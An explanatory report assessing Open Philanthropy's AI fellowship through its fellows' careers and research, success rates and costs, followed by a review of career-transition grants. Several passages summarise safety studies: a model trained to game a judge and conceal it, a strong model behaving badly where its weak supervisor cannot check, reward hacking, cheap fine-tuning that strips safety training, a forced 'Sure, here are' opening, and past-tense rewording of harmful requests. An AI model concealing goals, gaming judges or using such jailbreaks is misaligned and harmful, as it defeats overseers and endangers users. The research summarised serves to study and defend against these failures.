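Collin Burns had not yet started his doctorate when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2021, but he had done more relevant work than many older students. His list of papers includes the 57-subject test and a collection of competition mathematics problems, both written with Hendrycks. He was also second author to Hendrycks on *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which tested whether language models could predict ordinary moral judgements.

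His first major paper as a fellow, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), addresses the problem that a model's answer may differ from what the model has learned. A model trained on human writing may repeat a common mistake, and one trained to please people may give answers they want to hear. Burns and his colleagues instead looked for the truth in the model's internal activity, using a method that was not given the correct answers.

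They took a yes-or-no question, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, and gave the model two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". They recorded the model's internal activity for each version. A simple formula then turned each recording into a probability that the statement was true. Call these probabilities *p* for "yes" and *q* for "no". The researchers adjusted the formula over many questions to make this quantity as small as possible:

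(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. A formula that gave every answer a probability of 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% when the researchers simply asked the models. The gain was modest. A more striking result was that the method stayed accurate when the researchers prompted a model to give wrong answers.

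Later work cast doubt on whether the method finds a model's knowledge. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that many features besides truth satisfy the two conditions equally well. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to the end of each question, methods of this kind often sorted the questions by that word. When the questions included an invented character's opinion, the methods could detect that opinion instead of the truth.

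Burns returned to the problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which he co-wrote with Perez and which the bibliography *Collin Burns* lists among his recent papers. This time the researchers had a model label a set of examples so that each label was easy to predict from the rest and none contradicted another. They then trained the model on its own labels. On three sets of tasks, including checking answers to mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. The method fails when the model has no existing grasp of the concept being labelled, so it could not teach a model one person's unusual tastes.

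By 2023 Burns was at OpenAI, on a team set up to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. In a talk that December, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) said that such systems might arrive relatively soon and that his team had formed that July to prepare for them. Developers usually train a chatbot to behave well by having people judge its answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this stops working when people can no longer tell whether an answer is good.

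The team used a weak model in place of human supervisors, because nobody can yet test how people would supervise a machine much more capable than themselves in every way. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a task and used it to label new examples, many of which it got wrong. They then trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 would do no better than the small model if it merely copied the small model's labels, but it might come close to a GPT-4 trained on correct labels if the flawed ones were enough to bring out abilities it already had.

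The main measure is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers. If the small model scores 60% and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90%, a GPT-4 trained on the small model's labels recovers half of the gap by scoring 75%. On language tasks, the team found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half. When they also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over its supervisor's, it recovered nearly 80%, even with a very weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues described the result as close to the level of GPT-3.5.

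They got much worse results on the task most like real alignment work, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. There the simple method recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The comparison may also overstate how well the method works on other tasks, because GPT-4 had been trained on much human writing about them and needed little guidance, whereas future systems may have to do things that no person has written about.

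*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a strong model has a second aim that conflicts with the aim set by its weak supervisor. The strong model tended to behave well on matters the supervisor understood and badly on matters it did not. The problem grew with the gap in ability between the two models, though putting a model of intermediate strength between them helped somewhat.

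Burns later moved to Anthropic. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the US Department of Commerce then chose him to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. While he was completing the formalities, the department gave the post to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time over military use of its models.

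### Other fellows at AI companies and laboratories

Johannes Treutlein had begun studying the goals that models learn when Open Philanthropy selected him in 2022. By 2025 he was at Anthropic, where he worked on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether people could discover such a goal. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from an automatic judge by exploiting the judge's known errors, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, failed.

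Before that, Treutlein and Dami Choi, a 2020 fellow, had led *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained a model on the distances between well-known cities and an unnamed one. The model inferred that the unnamed city was Paris and could answer questions about it, although no training example named the city. A model might therefore be able to infer a dangerous fact from the rest of its training data even after every explicit mention of that fact is removed. The models were unreliable at such inferences, though, and often failed on more complicated problems.

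According to her CV, Dami Choi spent the first half of 2024 on the Astra Fellowship, which pairs people with experienced safety researchers, and joined Transluce, a safety organisation, that August. Her earlier work had mostly been on training neural networks faster. The Astra Fellowship may have influenced her move more than the Open Philanthropy fellowship she had won four years earlier.

Jenner was already committed to alignment when he won the award. He now lists his job as research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), he and his colleagues studied a network that picks a chess move without explicitly searching through future positions. From the network's internal activity, they could predict its best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, which suggests that it had learned to look ahead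 by itself. They selected positions where looking ahead was necessary, so the figure does not describe its play in general.

Tamkin's work at Anthropic is mostly about how people use AI. He says on his home page that he helped create an index of AI's effects on the economy and a system that finds patterns in conversations with Claude without exposing individual users. The first study for the index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), examined about four million conversations. Nearly half of the use was for software development or writing. In 57% of cases people used Claude to help with a task, and in 43% they had it do the task for them.

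He has also done interpretability research, which was not his main subject when he was selected. In a 2023 paper, summarised in FAR.AI's profile *Alex Tamkin*, he and two colleagues changed neural networks so that each layer used a short list of codes instead of a long string of numbers. Each code is either on or off, so a person can see which ones are active and switch codes on to steer the network. The change reduced the network's performance only slightly.

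Tamkin and Mu also wrote a paper together in 2022, on how a model can select the examples that would best clarify what its users want. Both were students of Noah Goodman at Stanford and would probably have worked together without the fellowship, so the paper is weak evidence that the fellowship helped build a community.

Clare Lyle has kept to the general theory of learning. She describes herself as a research scientist at DeepMind working on how systems learn from rewards and represent the world. A network trained for a long time on one task can become worse at learning new ones. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues traced this largely to changes in how the network's errors respond to small adjustments, and found that a standard technique for keeping its internal values in a steady range helped prevent it. The finding is useful to anyone who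 wants an AI system to keep learning, whether or not they care about safety.

### Langosco and goals that generalise wrongly

Lauro Langosco's main result also came a year before his award. An early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which he wrote with Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey and others, appeared in 2021.

The researchers trained a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the program learned to play very well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the far right. It could still jump over gaps and avoid monsters, but it was using those skills to pursue the wrong goal.

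The reward was correct, since the program received it only for getting the coin. But in training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so nothing in training favored learning one over the other. An incompetent program would have fallen into a gap. A very capable system with the wrong goal could do much more damage, and it would look safe as long as the test conditions resembled the training.

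The researchers made the program much better at going after the coin by moving it in just 2% of the training levels. This easy remedy requires knowing in advance which two goals the program might confuse. That is obvious with a coin in a video game, but a developer training a general assistant would have to anticipate a huge number of possible confusions.

DeepMind researchers soon found the same failure in other systems. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that learned from a few examples to ask for missing values before working out a sum. When nothing was missing, it still asked a pointless question before answering. Another group studied a program that Langosco and his colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*,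 2023). They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the program by altering them. The network seemed to contain several competing goals and to follow different ones depending on the program's position in the maze.

### University groups

Princeton Engineering's page *Peter Henderson* lists him as an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs who researches machine learning and AI law and policy. He has a law degree as well as a doctorate. When he was selected for the fellowship, he was working mainly on reliable decisions and careful evaluation. He began working on the safety training of chatbots later.

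In 2023 he, Xiangyu Qi and others showed that it was easy to undo that training. OpenAI let customers train one of its models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on their own examples. Training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it comply with nearly any request. Customers could also weaken its refusals somewhat by accident when they trained it on harmless examples.

A later paper from the same group, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), offers an explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model that starts by apologising will go on to refuse, but if an attacker can get it to start with "Sure, here are detailed instructions", it will usually provide them. The researchers trained models to refuse even after such an opening, which made several kinds of attack less effective. MATS, a training programme for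 safety researchers, lists Henderson as a mentor on its page *Peter Henderson*. One of his proposed projects would measure how uneven a model's abilities are, since a model that is excellent at most things may fail unexpectedly at others.

By 2022 Maksym Andriushchenko had an established record in robustness research, including a widely used public ranking of defences against attacks on image classifiers. He then turned to language models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), he and Nicolas Flammarion reworded harmful requests to GPT-4o in the past tense, asking, for example, how people used to make a weapon instead of how to make one. With 20 attempts per request, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 1% to 88%. Adding past-tense examples to the safety training largely solved the problem, much as moving the coin solved Langosco's. By 2025 Andriushchenko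 was leading a safety and alignment group in Tübingen.

Liu writes that her goal is to build controllable machine intelligence that serves humanity safely. She held the fellowship from 2020 to 2023, then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton before starting at the University of Texas at Austin in 2024. She also works one day a week at Google. Her subject, people's preferences, has hardly changed since she was selected. In a 2024 paper, she and two colleagues trained language models to adapt to individual users instead of averaging everyone's preferences, as the usual method does.

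Before the award, Tan Zhi-Xuan was working on inferring people's goals, but has since come to doubt that preferences are the right target for AI alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan and three colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that people often have no stable preferences to learn. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects could negotiate and agree on, as they might for a doctor or a teacher. The argument is philosophical, and the paper does not specify who would negotiate or how a developer would train a system to follow the agreed standards.

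Jagadeesan uses ideas from economics to study safety. When she was selected, she was studying the incentives that algorithms create, and in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) she, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt applied the same approach to competition between AI developers. A large company faces more pressure to make its models safe because it has a reputation to lose. In their mathematical model, a newcomer under less pressure can compete with less data than the large company has, which makes it easier to enter the market. The newcomer gains this advantage by being less safe.

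Three of the 2022 fellows published alignment research as doctoral students, continuing the work they had proposed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, defines reward hacking as what happens when a measure that normally correlates with the real goal stops doing so once a system optimises hard for that measure. It proposes penalising the system for reaching situations that are rare under ordinary, acceptable behaviour. Cynthia Chen and two colleagues used geometry to define a safe region in a language model's internal activity, and steered the model back when it left that region. Usman Anwar led a 2024 survey, with dozens of co-authors, that set out 18 basic problems in making language models safe and more than 200 research questions.

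Zhijing Jin has extended her work on language models to how they behave in groups. For *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), she, Giorgio Piatti and others had AI agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, over several simulated months. If the agents took too much, the resource ran out. Even with the best model, the resource survived in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

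### Start-ups and drug design

Stanislav Fort, a physicist by training, worked on Claude at Anthropic before co-founding AISLE, according to WebExpo's *Hunting for Zero Days with AI*. The company uses AI to find previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. His co-founder Jaya Baloo told Open Source Security (2026) that they originally wanted to speed up confirming flaws and fixing them without breaking anything else. Fort decided to build a new scanner as well, although she kept telling him that the world did not need another one.

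In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced twelve security flaws, and AISLE had found all of them with its scanner. Finding such flaws helps protect against cyberattacks, including attacks by AI, but it does not make AI systems themselves more trustworthy. Fort has also worked on that problem. In 2024 he proposed a defence for image classifiers that combined views of a picture at several resolutions, but other researchers soon broke it.

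Cody Coleman was trying to make machine learning cheaper and easier to use when Open Philanthropy selected him, and he has continued that work commercially. His company, Coactive AI, makes software that lets businesses search their images, audio and video, according to MIT's *Helping machines understand visual content with AI* (2025). HumanX's *Cody Coleman*, a speaker biography for an April 2026 conference, lists him as Coactive's chief executive. Jared Quincy Davis founded Foundry, later renamed Mithril, which rents out computing power for AI. Cheaper computing serves the goal he had described to Open Philanthropy of speeding up technological progress.

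Frances Ding moved from research on algorithmic fairness to biology, in which she already had a degree. While a fellow, she helped replace an old census dataset that researchers had overused to test whether algorithms were fair. Her 2024 thesis was on measures of success in machine learning, "from Fairness and Interpretability to Protein Design", according to the bibliography *Frances Ding*. The Org's *Frances Ding* lists her as a machine learning scientist at the drug company Genentech. She co-wrote *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024), which compares general language models with a specialised program at designing biological sequences under strict constraints. The paper states that none of its possible consequences for society needs highlighting. Machine learning conferences suggest that sentence to every author, so it is poor evidence of what she thinks about AI's long-term effects.

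## How many of the bets on fellows paid off?

Between about a third and nearly nine-tenths of the 41 fellows count as successes, depending on what the fellowship was meant to achieve. Going by their last known positions and publications, thirteen work mainly on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Fourteen more work on making AI systems reliable or understandable, or on AI's effects on society. Another nine have influential jobs in AI that have little to do with safety.

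Open Philanthropy's own wording supports more than one standard for judging whether a fellow succeeded. It funded the fellowship because it saw civilisation-scale risks, which suggests a strict standard. But its mandate was broad enough that a fellow could act on it from almost any influential job in the field, which suggests a looser one.

Under the strict standard, a fellow counts if their main work is now reducing catastrophic risk from AI, including research on aligning advanced systems. The middle standard adds people who work mainly on robustness, interpretability or AI's effects on society. The broad standard adds anyone who runs or co-founded an AI company, leads a university research group in AI, or does research at a leading AI company. Fellows whose current job is unknown are classified by their last known job or published work.

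| Class | Strict | Added by the middle standard | Added by the broad standard | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | Berkenkamp, Fong, Raghunathan | Brown, Janner, Maddison | Gauthier |
| 2019 | – | Adebayo, Ilyas, Kalluri, Lydia Liu, Milli | Gomez, Simchowitz | Karamcheti |
| 2020 | Choi, Hendrycks, Perez | Henderson, Leqi Liu, Tamkin | Coleman, Fort, Lyle | Ding |
| 2021 | Burns, Mu | Jagadeesan, Tan | Davis | – |
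| 2022 | Andriushchenko, Anwar, Chen, Gleave, Jenner, Laidlaw, Langosco, Treutlein | Jin | – | Huang, Kunin |

The next table shows the cost per success, which is the $8.71 million that Open Philanthropy lists for the five classes divided by the number of successes. The last column shows the range of results if all the doubtful cases are counted as successes or all as failures.

| Standard | Successes | Success rate | Cost per success | Range with doubtful cases |
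|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13 of 41 | 32% | $670,000 | 10 to 19 people, $871,000 to $458,000 each |
| Middle | 27 of 41 | 66% | $323,000 | 25 to 29 people, $348,000 to $300,000 each |
| Broad | 36 of 41 | 88% | $242,000 | 31 to 37 people, $281,000 to $235,000 each |

These cost estimates are probably a little low. Good Ventures lists $1.3 million for the 2021 class instead of $1 million, and the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows in 2022. If those five cost as much as their classmates, the institute's share was about $540,000. Adding that share and the 2021 difference would raise the cost per strict success to about $735,000.

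### The doubtful cases

Three of the thirteen strict successes are debatable. Dami Choi works at Transluce, whose tools for understanding AI systems could equally be classed as interpretability. Collin Burns has spent years on how to supervise systems smarter than people, but his current job is unknown. Lauro Langosco's current job is also unknown, and the first version of his main result came out before his award.

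Six others could arguably move up. Andrew Ilyas makes the most explicit case for himself. In his Future of Life Institute profile, which lists him as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, he calls the failures of image classifiers "a direct microcosm of the alignment problem". He says the classifiers had a valid way of interpreting the data that didn't match the human one, and that his later research aims at systems that behave as intended in unfamiliar conditions. But the institute had asked him for an example of his research interests related to existential safety, which invites people to describe their work in those terms, and his best-known papers are about robustness.

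Aditi Raghunathan is a similar case. According to Princeton University's announcement of a talk by her, she studies failures in the most advanced models to develop methods that make them "robust and safe". She also planned to discuss how to make models more creative at tasks such as scientific discovery, which is closer to capabilities research.

The other four are Peter Henderson, Leqi Liu, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Zhijing Jin. Henderson studies AI and the law as well as how easily people can undo a model's safety training. Liu wants machine intelligence that people can control, though her papers are mostly about adapting models to individual users. Tan works on alignment, but focuses more on whose standards a system should follow than on catastrophe. Jin held a fellowship reserved for existential safety and now studies whether AI agents cooperate, as part of wider research on language models. Counting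 all alignment research as work on catastrophic risk would add at least Tan to the total.

Julius Adebayo stays in the middle group, although his *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) opens with a warning about the "march toward superintelligence". His company's product is a model that people can inspect and steer, which is interpretability work whatever his motive.

The middle standard has fewer borderline cases. Felix Berkenkamp's research is about safety in a narrow sense, which Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp* describes as satisfying constraints while a system explores. Pratyusha Kalluri's present post is unknown, but her research on society is substantial. Nature Asia reports that her study of surveillance covered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. Stanislav Fort and Max Simchowitz fall just outside the group. Fort has worked on defending image classifiers but now mainly looks for flaws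 in ordinary software. Simchowitz's home page, *Max Simchowitz*, mentions an interest in how systems perform under conditions unlike their training. His 2026 papers, listed in ML Anthology's *Simchowitz, Max*, include work on controlling robots and on helping language models benefit from longer thinking.

The broad standard is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as influence. Aidan Gomez clearly meets it. He runs Cohere, and AI for Good's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez* lists him as a member of its global commission. Cody Coleman and Jared Quincy Davis also run AI companies, but it is less clear how the head of a video-search or computer-rental business could influence the long-term effects of AI. Burns, Kalluri and Langosco meet the broad standard only because they meet a narrower one, and they would not count if a known post were required. Siddharth Karamcheti might well qualify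 if his present job were known.

### Early and late classes

None of the fifteen fellows from 2018 and 2019 meets the strict standard, while half of the later fellows do. The gap narrows under the middle standard and disappears under the broad one.

| Standard | 2018–2019 | Cost per success | 2020–2022 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 of 15 | no successes | 13 of 26 (50%) | $395,000 |
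| Middle | 8 of 15 (53%) | $446,000 | 19 of 26 (73%) | $271,000 |
| Broad | 13 of 15 (87%) | $275,000 | 23 of 26 (88%) | $223,000 |

Chance could easily explain the middle row. If the 27 successes had been spread at random among the 41 fellows, the first two classes would have had eight or fewer about one time in six. The strict row is much harder to explain by chance, since all thirteen successes would have landed in the later classes only about one time in 1,700.

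That figure depends heavily on the 2022 class, though, which supplied eight of the thirteen. Without that class, the comparison is between none of fifteen and five of fifteen, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If Choi and Burns are not counted among those five, the probability rises to 11%. The fellows were also not independent draws, because many shared supervisors and five of the 2022 class had won the same second award. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the 2022 class turned out differently from the first two classes, but much less safe to say so of the 2020 and 2021 classes.

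Selection probably accounts for a good part of the difference. Fifteen fellows already described alignment or safety as part of their own research when Open Philanthropy chose them, and twelve of them were in the later classes. Nine of the fifteen (60%) now meet the strict standard, compared with four of the other 26 (15%): Maksym Andriushchenko, Choi, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez.

This weakens the idea that the fellowship recruited talented outsiders. If the purpose was to bring in people who had not yet taken up the problem, the strict count falls from thirteen to four, and the cost per success is about $2.2 million. Even four may be too high, because Perez was already working on questions that people cannot answer themselves, and Andriushchenko was already working on robustness.

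The later fellows also had many more safety jobs to choose from. A student who started in 2018 was well into a doctorate before Anthropic existed, and Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave did not found their organisations until 2022. More routes into the field have since opened. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* draws on profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. At MATS, the training programme where Henderson is a mentor, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and a cohort has about 120 places. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past participants in its fellows programme joined the company to work full-time on safety. Funding has also grown, and according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, that team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025.

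Jobs that appeared in 2022 would have had more effect on someone starting a doctorate then than on someone finishing one, because people tend to settle on a subject during the doctorate and choose an employer at the end of it. The early fellows could still take these jobs, and Noam Brown or Michael Janner could presumably move to a safety team at any time.

Another reason not to read too much into the later results is that several of the 2022 successes, including Usman Anwar and Cynthia Chen, were still doctoral students at last report. Unlike the early fellows, they had not yet had to choose between a safety job and a better-paid one elsewhere.

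### How much depends on two people?

Hendrycks and Gleave are the two fellows who founded safety organisations. Removing them from the strict count leaves eleven successes and raises the cost per success by less than a fifth, to about $792,000, so on that measure the programme does not depend much on those two.

But a simple count gives the founder of an organisation the same weight as a doctoral student. Gleave's FAR.AI had more than 30 staff in 2025, more than twice the number of strict successes in the whole fellowship. Hendrycks's centre got the heads of three leading AI companies to sign a statement about extinction. Suppose each founder has done as much good as *w* of the other eleven people. The two founders' share of the total is then 2*w* / (2*w* + 11), which is 15% if *w* is 1, about 65% if *w* is 10, and about 85% if *w* is 30. Anyone who accepts the theory that a few large successes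 produce most of the value must expect one of the higher figures, and so must judge the five classes of fellows mostly by these two careers.

Those two careers also cost far more than the fellowship spent on them. Open Philanthropy gave Hendrycks's centre about $9.2 million in 2022 and 2023, more than it spent on all 41 fellows, so funding his doctorate was only a small part of what the centre's achievements cost. Both men were already doing safety research when Open Philanthropy chose them, so neither needed persuading to enter the field.

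### Did the money help people speed up AI?

The nine fellows who meet only the broad standard count as successes if the goal is influence, but they may be worse than failures if some of them are bringing dangerous systems closer. At least five (Brown, Davis, Gomez, Janner and Clare Lyle) work mainly on making AI more capable or on making the computing it uses cheaper. Based on the average cost for their classes, their fellowships cost about $1.1 million, an eighth of the total.

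This could be a harm by Open Philanthropy's own reasoning. Open Philanthropy told applicants that there was a reasonable chance of AI systems much more capable than any human group within a few decades, and that such systems would probably come to account for the vast majority of human influence over the world. It would then be very important that they did what their designers intended. A researcher whose work speeds up their arrival leaves everyone else less time to solve alignment. AI companies already pay well for such work, so it hardly needed philanthropic funding.

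The Future of Life Institute bases its fellowship terms on the view that joining a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind does more harm than good, even on a safety team. By that standard, four of the strict successes (Erik Jenner, Mu, Perez and Johannes Treutlein) would count as failures, leaving nine successes at a cost of $968,000 each. Jenner and Treutlein had held the institute's own award, though it may have adopted its current terms later.

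It is very hard to say how much any one person changed the speed of AI. Brown has the strongest claim to having made a difference. Latent Space notes that DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed OpenAI into reasoning models shortly after o1, which suggests that the work affected the whole industry, but also that competitors may have been close to the same idea. The two groups would cancel out if each of the five did 2.6 times as much harm as the average strict success did good. A funder who expects most of the good to come from one or two exceptional people should expect the harm to be just as concentrated, so a single breakthrough in capabilities could outweigh a dozen solid careers in safety.

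The fellows were never asked to avoid capabilities research. Their mandate was broad, and Open Philanthropy described Gomez's plan to scale up neural networks when it announced his award. He and the others broke no promise, but Open Philanthropy can still be criticized for choosing not to set such a condition.

Another reply is that it helps to have people who care about safety inside the companies. That is convincing for Perez, Mu and Treutlein, whose studies at Anthropic of hidden behaviour in models gave outsiders evidence about how safety training and testing can fail. It is plausible for Brown, who has used his standing at OpenAI to argue that the industry spends too little on testing its models. The case is much weaker for Janner, who lists no safety research among his selected publications, and for Gomez, who has called existential risk an unproductive subject for public policy. The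 argument also depends on influence such as delaying a model or changing how it was released, and it is hard to find a fellow who used a company job to do either.

The best-supported reply is that these people would have finished their doctorates anyway, so their stipends deserve little of the blame for what they went on to do. Brown had already built Libratus when he won the award. Gomez had helped invent the transformer and was still working at Google.

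But the same reasoning applies to the successes. Hendrycks, Gleave and most of the 2022 class were also strong students at good universities, and they were already working on safety. If the fellowship is not responsible for o1, it is not responsible for the Center for AI Safety either, unless there is some reason to think it influenced one career more than the other. The price of a safety researcher is $670,000 only if the grant caused all thirteen careers, and it doubles if the grant caused half of them. MATS similarly warns that when its alumni credit the programme with their careers, they are giving a subjective view and not a controlled estimate.

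## How are transition grants awarded?

Applicants for transition grants now apply to BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Coefficient Giving moved the programme there on 4 September 2026, according to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. For the six years before that, Coefficient Giving chose the recipients itself. It required applicants to show that they needed the money, which it did not require of fellowship applicants. It was therefore assessing in advance whether a grant would make a difference, which is hard to determine for the fellows in hindsight.

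### From graduate study to any career stage

Open Philanthropy launched the programme in 2020 for people at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy's *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future* describes support "primarily" for graduate study, with some money for other one-off ways to build skills and credentials. In its 2025 rules, Coefficient Giving still defined "improving the long-term future" as affecting the course of civilisation over millions of years or more, for instance by preventing human extinction.

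Open Philanthropy later renamed the programme "career development and transition funding" and opened it to people at every career stage. It also made clear that it would pay for much more than degrees. It said it had already been funding such proposals and still expected graduate study to account for a large fraction of the grants. The new rules therefore mostly described existing practice, apart from the invitation to older applicants.

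In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy merged the separate biosecurity scholarship into the programme but said it might split the two again. The date of these changes is uncertain. Open Philanthropy still used the old name for grants in February 2022 and had adopted the new one by September 2023. A bibliography dates Coefficient Giving's page for the renamed programme to 2022, but the funder was still recording biosecurity scholarships in 2023, so 2023 is at least as likely.

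### What applicants sent in

By mid-2026, Coefficient Giving limited the proposal and personal statement to 250 words each, half of what it had allowed a year earlier. Applicants also submitted a budget of up to half a page, a CV of up to two pages, their university transcripts and answers to a few other questions. The list of application materials did not include letters of recommendation, which the fellowship had required.

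People applying to universities usually did not yet know which would admit them. They could cover several similar courses in one grant application, such as several law and public policy degrees that would all lead to government work. Someone choosing between public policy and a history doctorate had to submit two grant applications, because each plan led to a different career.

Staff then assessed the application, sometimes with help from outside advisers. They could ask for more information or hold a short video interview. Coefficient Giving aimed to decide within six weeks and could move faster for people who needed an early answer. Fellowship decisions had taken about six months, which would be too slow for someone deciding whether to leave a job or accept a university place.

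There was no deadline and no fixed number of grants. Coefficient Giving intended to fund every application above its general bar for the programme, so good applicants would not lose out in a crowded year. This made assessment harder, because assessors had to apply the same standard for years without comparing candidates side by side, as a panel choosing a class of fellows can. There is no known selection rate, so it is unclear how high the bar was.

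### The tests

Coefficient Giving wanted applicants for transition grants to have "deeply engaged" with questions about catastrophic risk or the long-term future, whereas the fellowship had asked only for an interest in AI's long-term effects. Applicants for the grants also needed skills that could lead to a substantial contribution.

Applicants then had to explain how the activity would get them into a particular career and how that career could reduce the risk. Many people can explain the first part. For example, a machine learning course helps someone get a machine learning job, but most of those jobs do nothing for safety. Coefficient Giving accepted that plans might be uncertain or even unlikely to work, but it wanted evidence that the applicant had thought about the plan critically and in reasonable detail.

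The last test was need, and applicants passed if they could not find enough money elsewhere or if their other funding came with serious restrictions, such as a fixed research topic or teaching duties. Coefficient Giving warned that it might turn down promising people who had equivalent support. Recipients had to report any other income during the grant, including wages and fellowships, and any change in their degree enrolment. The funder could then change the size or length of the grant. This reporting duty did not appear in the 2025 rules.

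### Two examples

Coefficient Giving said it would consider, for example, a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine learning curriculum and try some interpretability projects. To pass the test of engagement, the physicist would have to say which danger interpretability might reduce. It could, for example, help people discover a goal that a model is concealing. Saying "AI is important and I find neural networks fascinating" would not be enough.

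The doctorate is good evidence of mathematical ability and persistence, but weaker evidence that the physicist can run machine learning experiments, so even one small finished project would strengthen the application. The weakest part of the plan is what happens after the six months. Study and projects might lead to a place on a training programme and then to a research job, but programmes such as MATS reject most applicants. A careful applicant would explain what they would do if they didn't get in.

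The physicist should pass the need test easily, because universities and employers rarely pay people to teach themselves a new subject. If the physicist were offered a paid research post in the third month, they would have to report it and might lose the rest of the grant.

The need test is much harder to pass for another of Coefficient Giving's example applicants, a final-year undergraduate who wants a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning to work on AI risk. A student with the usual funded doctoral place at an American university would need to show that the funding came with real constraints, such as unrelated research or heavy teaching. A student applying for a master's degree could show need more easily, since universities are less likely to pay for one.

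The other tests also involve more guesswork here. An undergraduate's transcript shows how well they learn what others already know, which is a poor guide to how well they will do research. The plan covers five years or more, during which the student may lose interest in safety or the field may change greatly. Students would often apply before hearing from universities, so Coefficient Giving could not be sure how much funding they would need when it decided. It could correct the grant later because recipients had to report other income.

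### Need and the fellowship

The PhD fellowship did not test whether applicants needed the funding. In 2022, five of its fellows were also Future of Life Institute fellows. Under the rules for transition grants, Open Philanthropy could have refused all five, because their other awards would probably have counted as equivalent support.

The two policies suited different aims. The fellowship was also meant to draw students towards a subject and a community, which could help even those with a comfortable stipend. A transition grant mainly gives the recipient time, so it helps much less if the applicant already has that time.

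The need test is only a rough guide to whether a grant will change anything, because people without other funding can still change careers by using savings or studying in the evenings. Coefficient Giving's examples include a former senior engineer from an AI company who wants six months to explore the field. Such a person may have no other offer of funding but may well be able to afford the time off. It is unclear from the published rules whether savings counted.

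A commenter named Jason suggested a stricter kind of test in reply to Rose (2024), *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. Open Philanthropy was about to stop paying undergraduates to run student groups, and Jason worried that only those with family money could then afford to do the work and gain the experience. He proposed still paying students who received need-based financial aid or would have to give up a paid job. A funder can check these facts fairly easily, but they only indicate how poor someone is. A student from a poor family may be just as determined to enter the field without a grant.

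### BlueDot takes over

BlueDot's own programme was only a few months old when it took over Coefficient Giving's in September 2026. In March BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge* described transition grants that were still in development. By April BlueDot was inviting proposals of one or two pages, but only from people in its own network, such as those who had taken or taught its courses (BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*). In May Coefficient Giving announced that the two organisations would jointly assess applications to its programme for several weeks, and that Coefficient Giving would make the final decisions. In July the *Opportunities Board*, a job board for people interested in effective altruism, carried BlueDot's advertisement for someone to lead the grants.

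BlueDot Impact now makes the decisions, and applicants no longer need a connection with it. It first checks whether one of its other grants would suit the request better. If the application looks promising, it may read a sample of the applicant's work, consult an expert or contact a reference, and it interviews some applicants. The table compares BlueDot's terms in November 2026 with those of Coefficient Giving shortly before the move.

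| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | Applicant proposes a budget | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Target for a decision | Six weeks | About two weeks |
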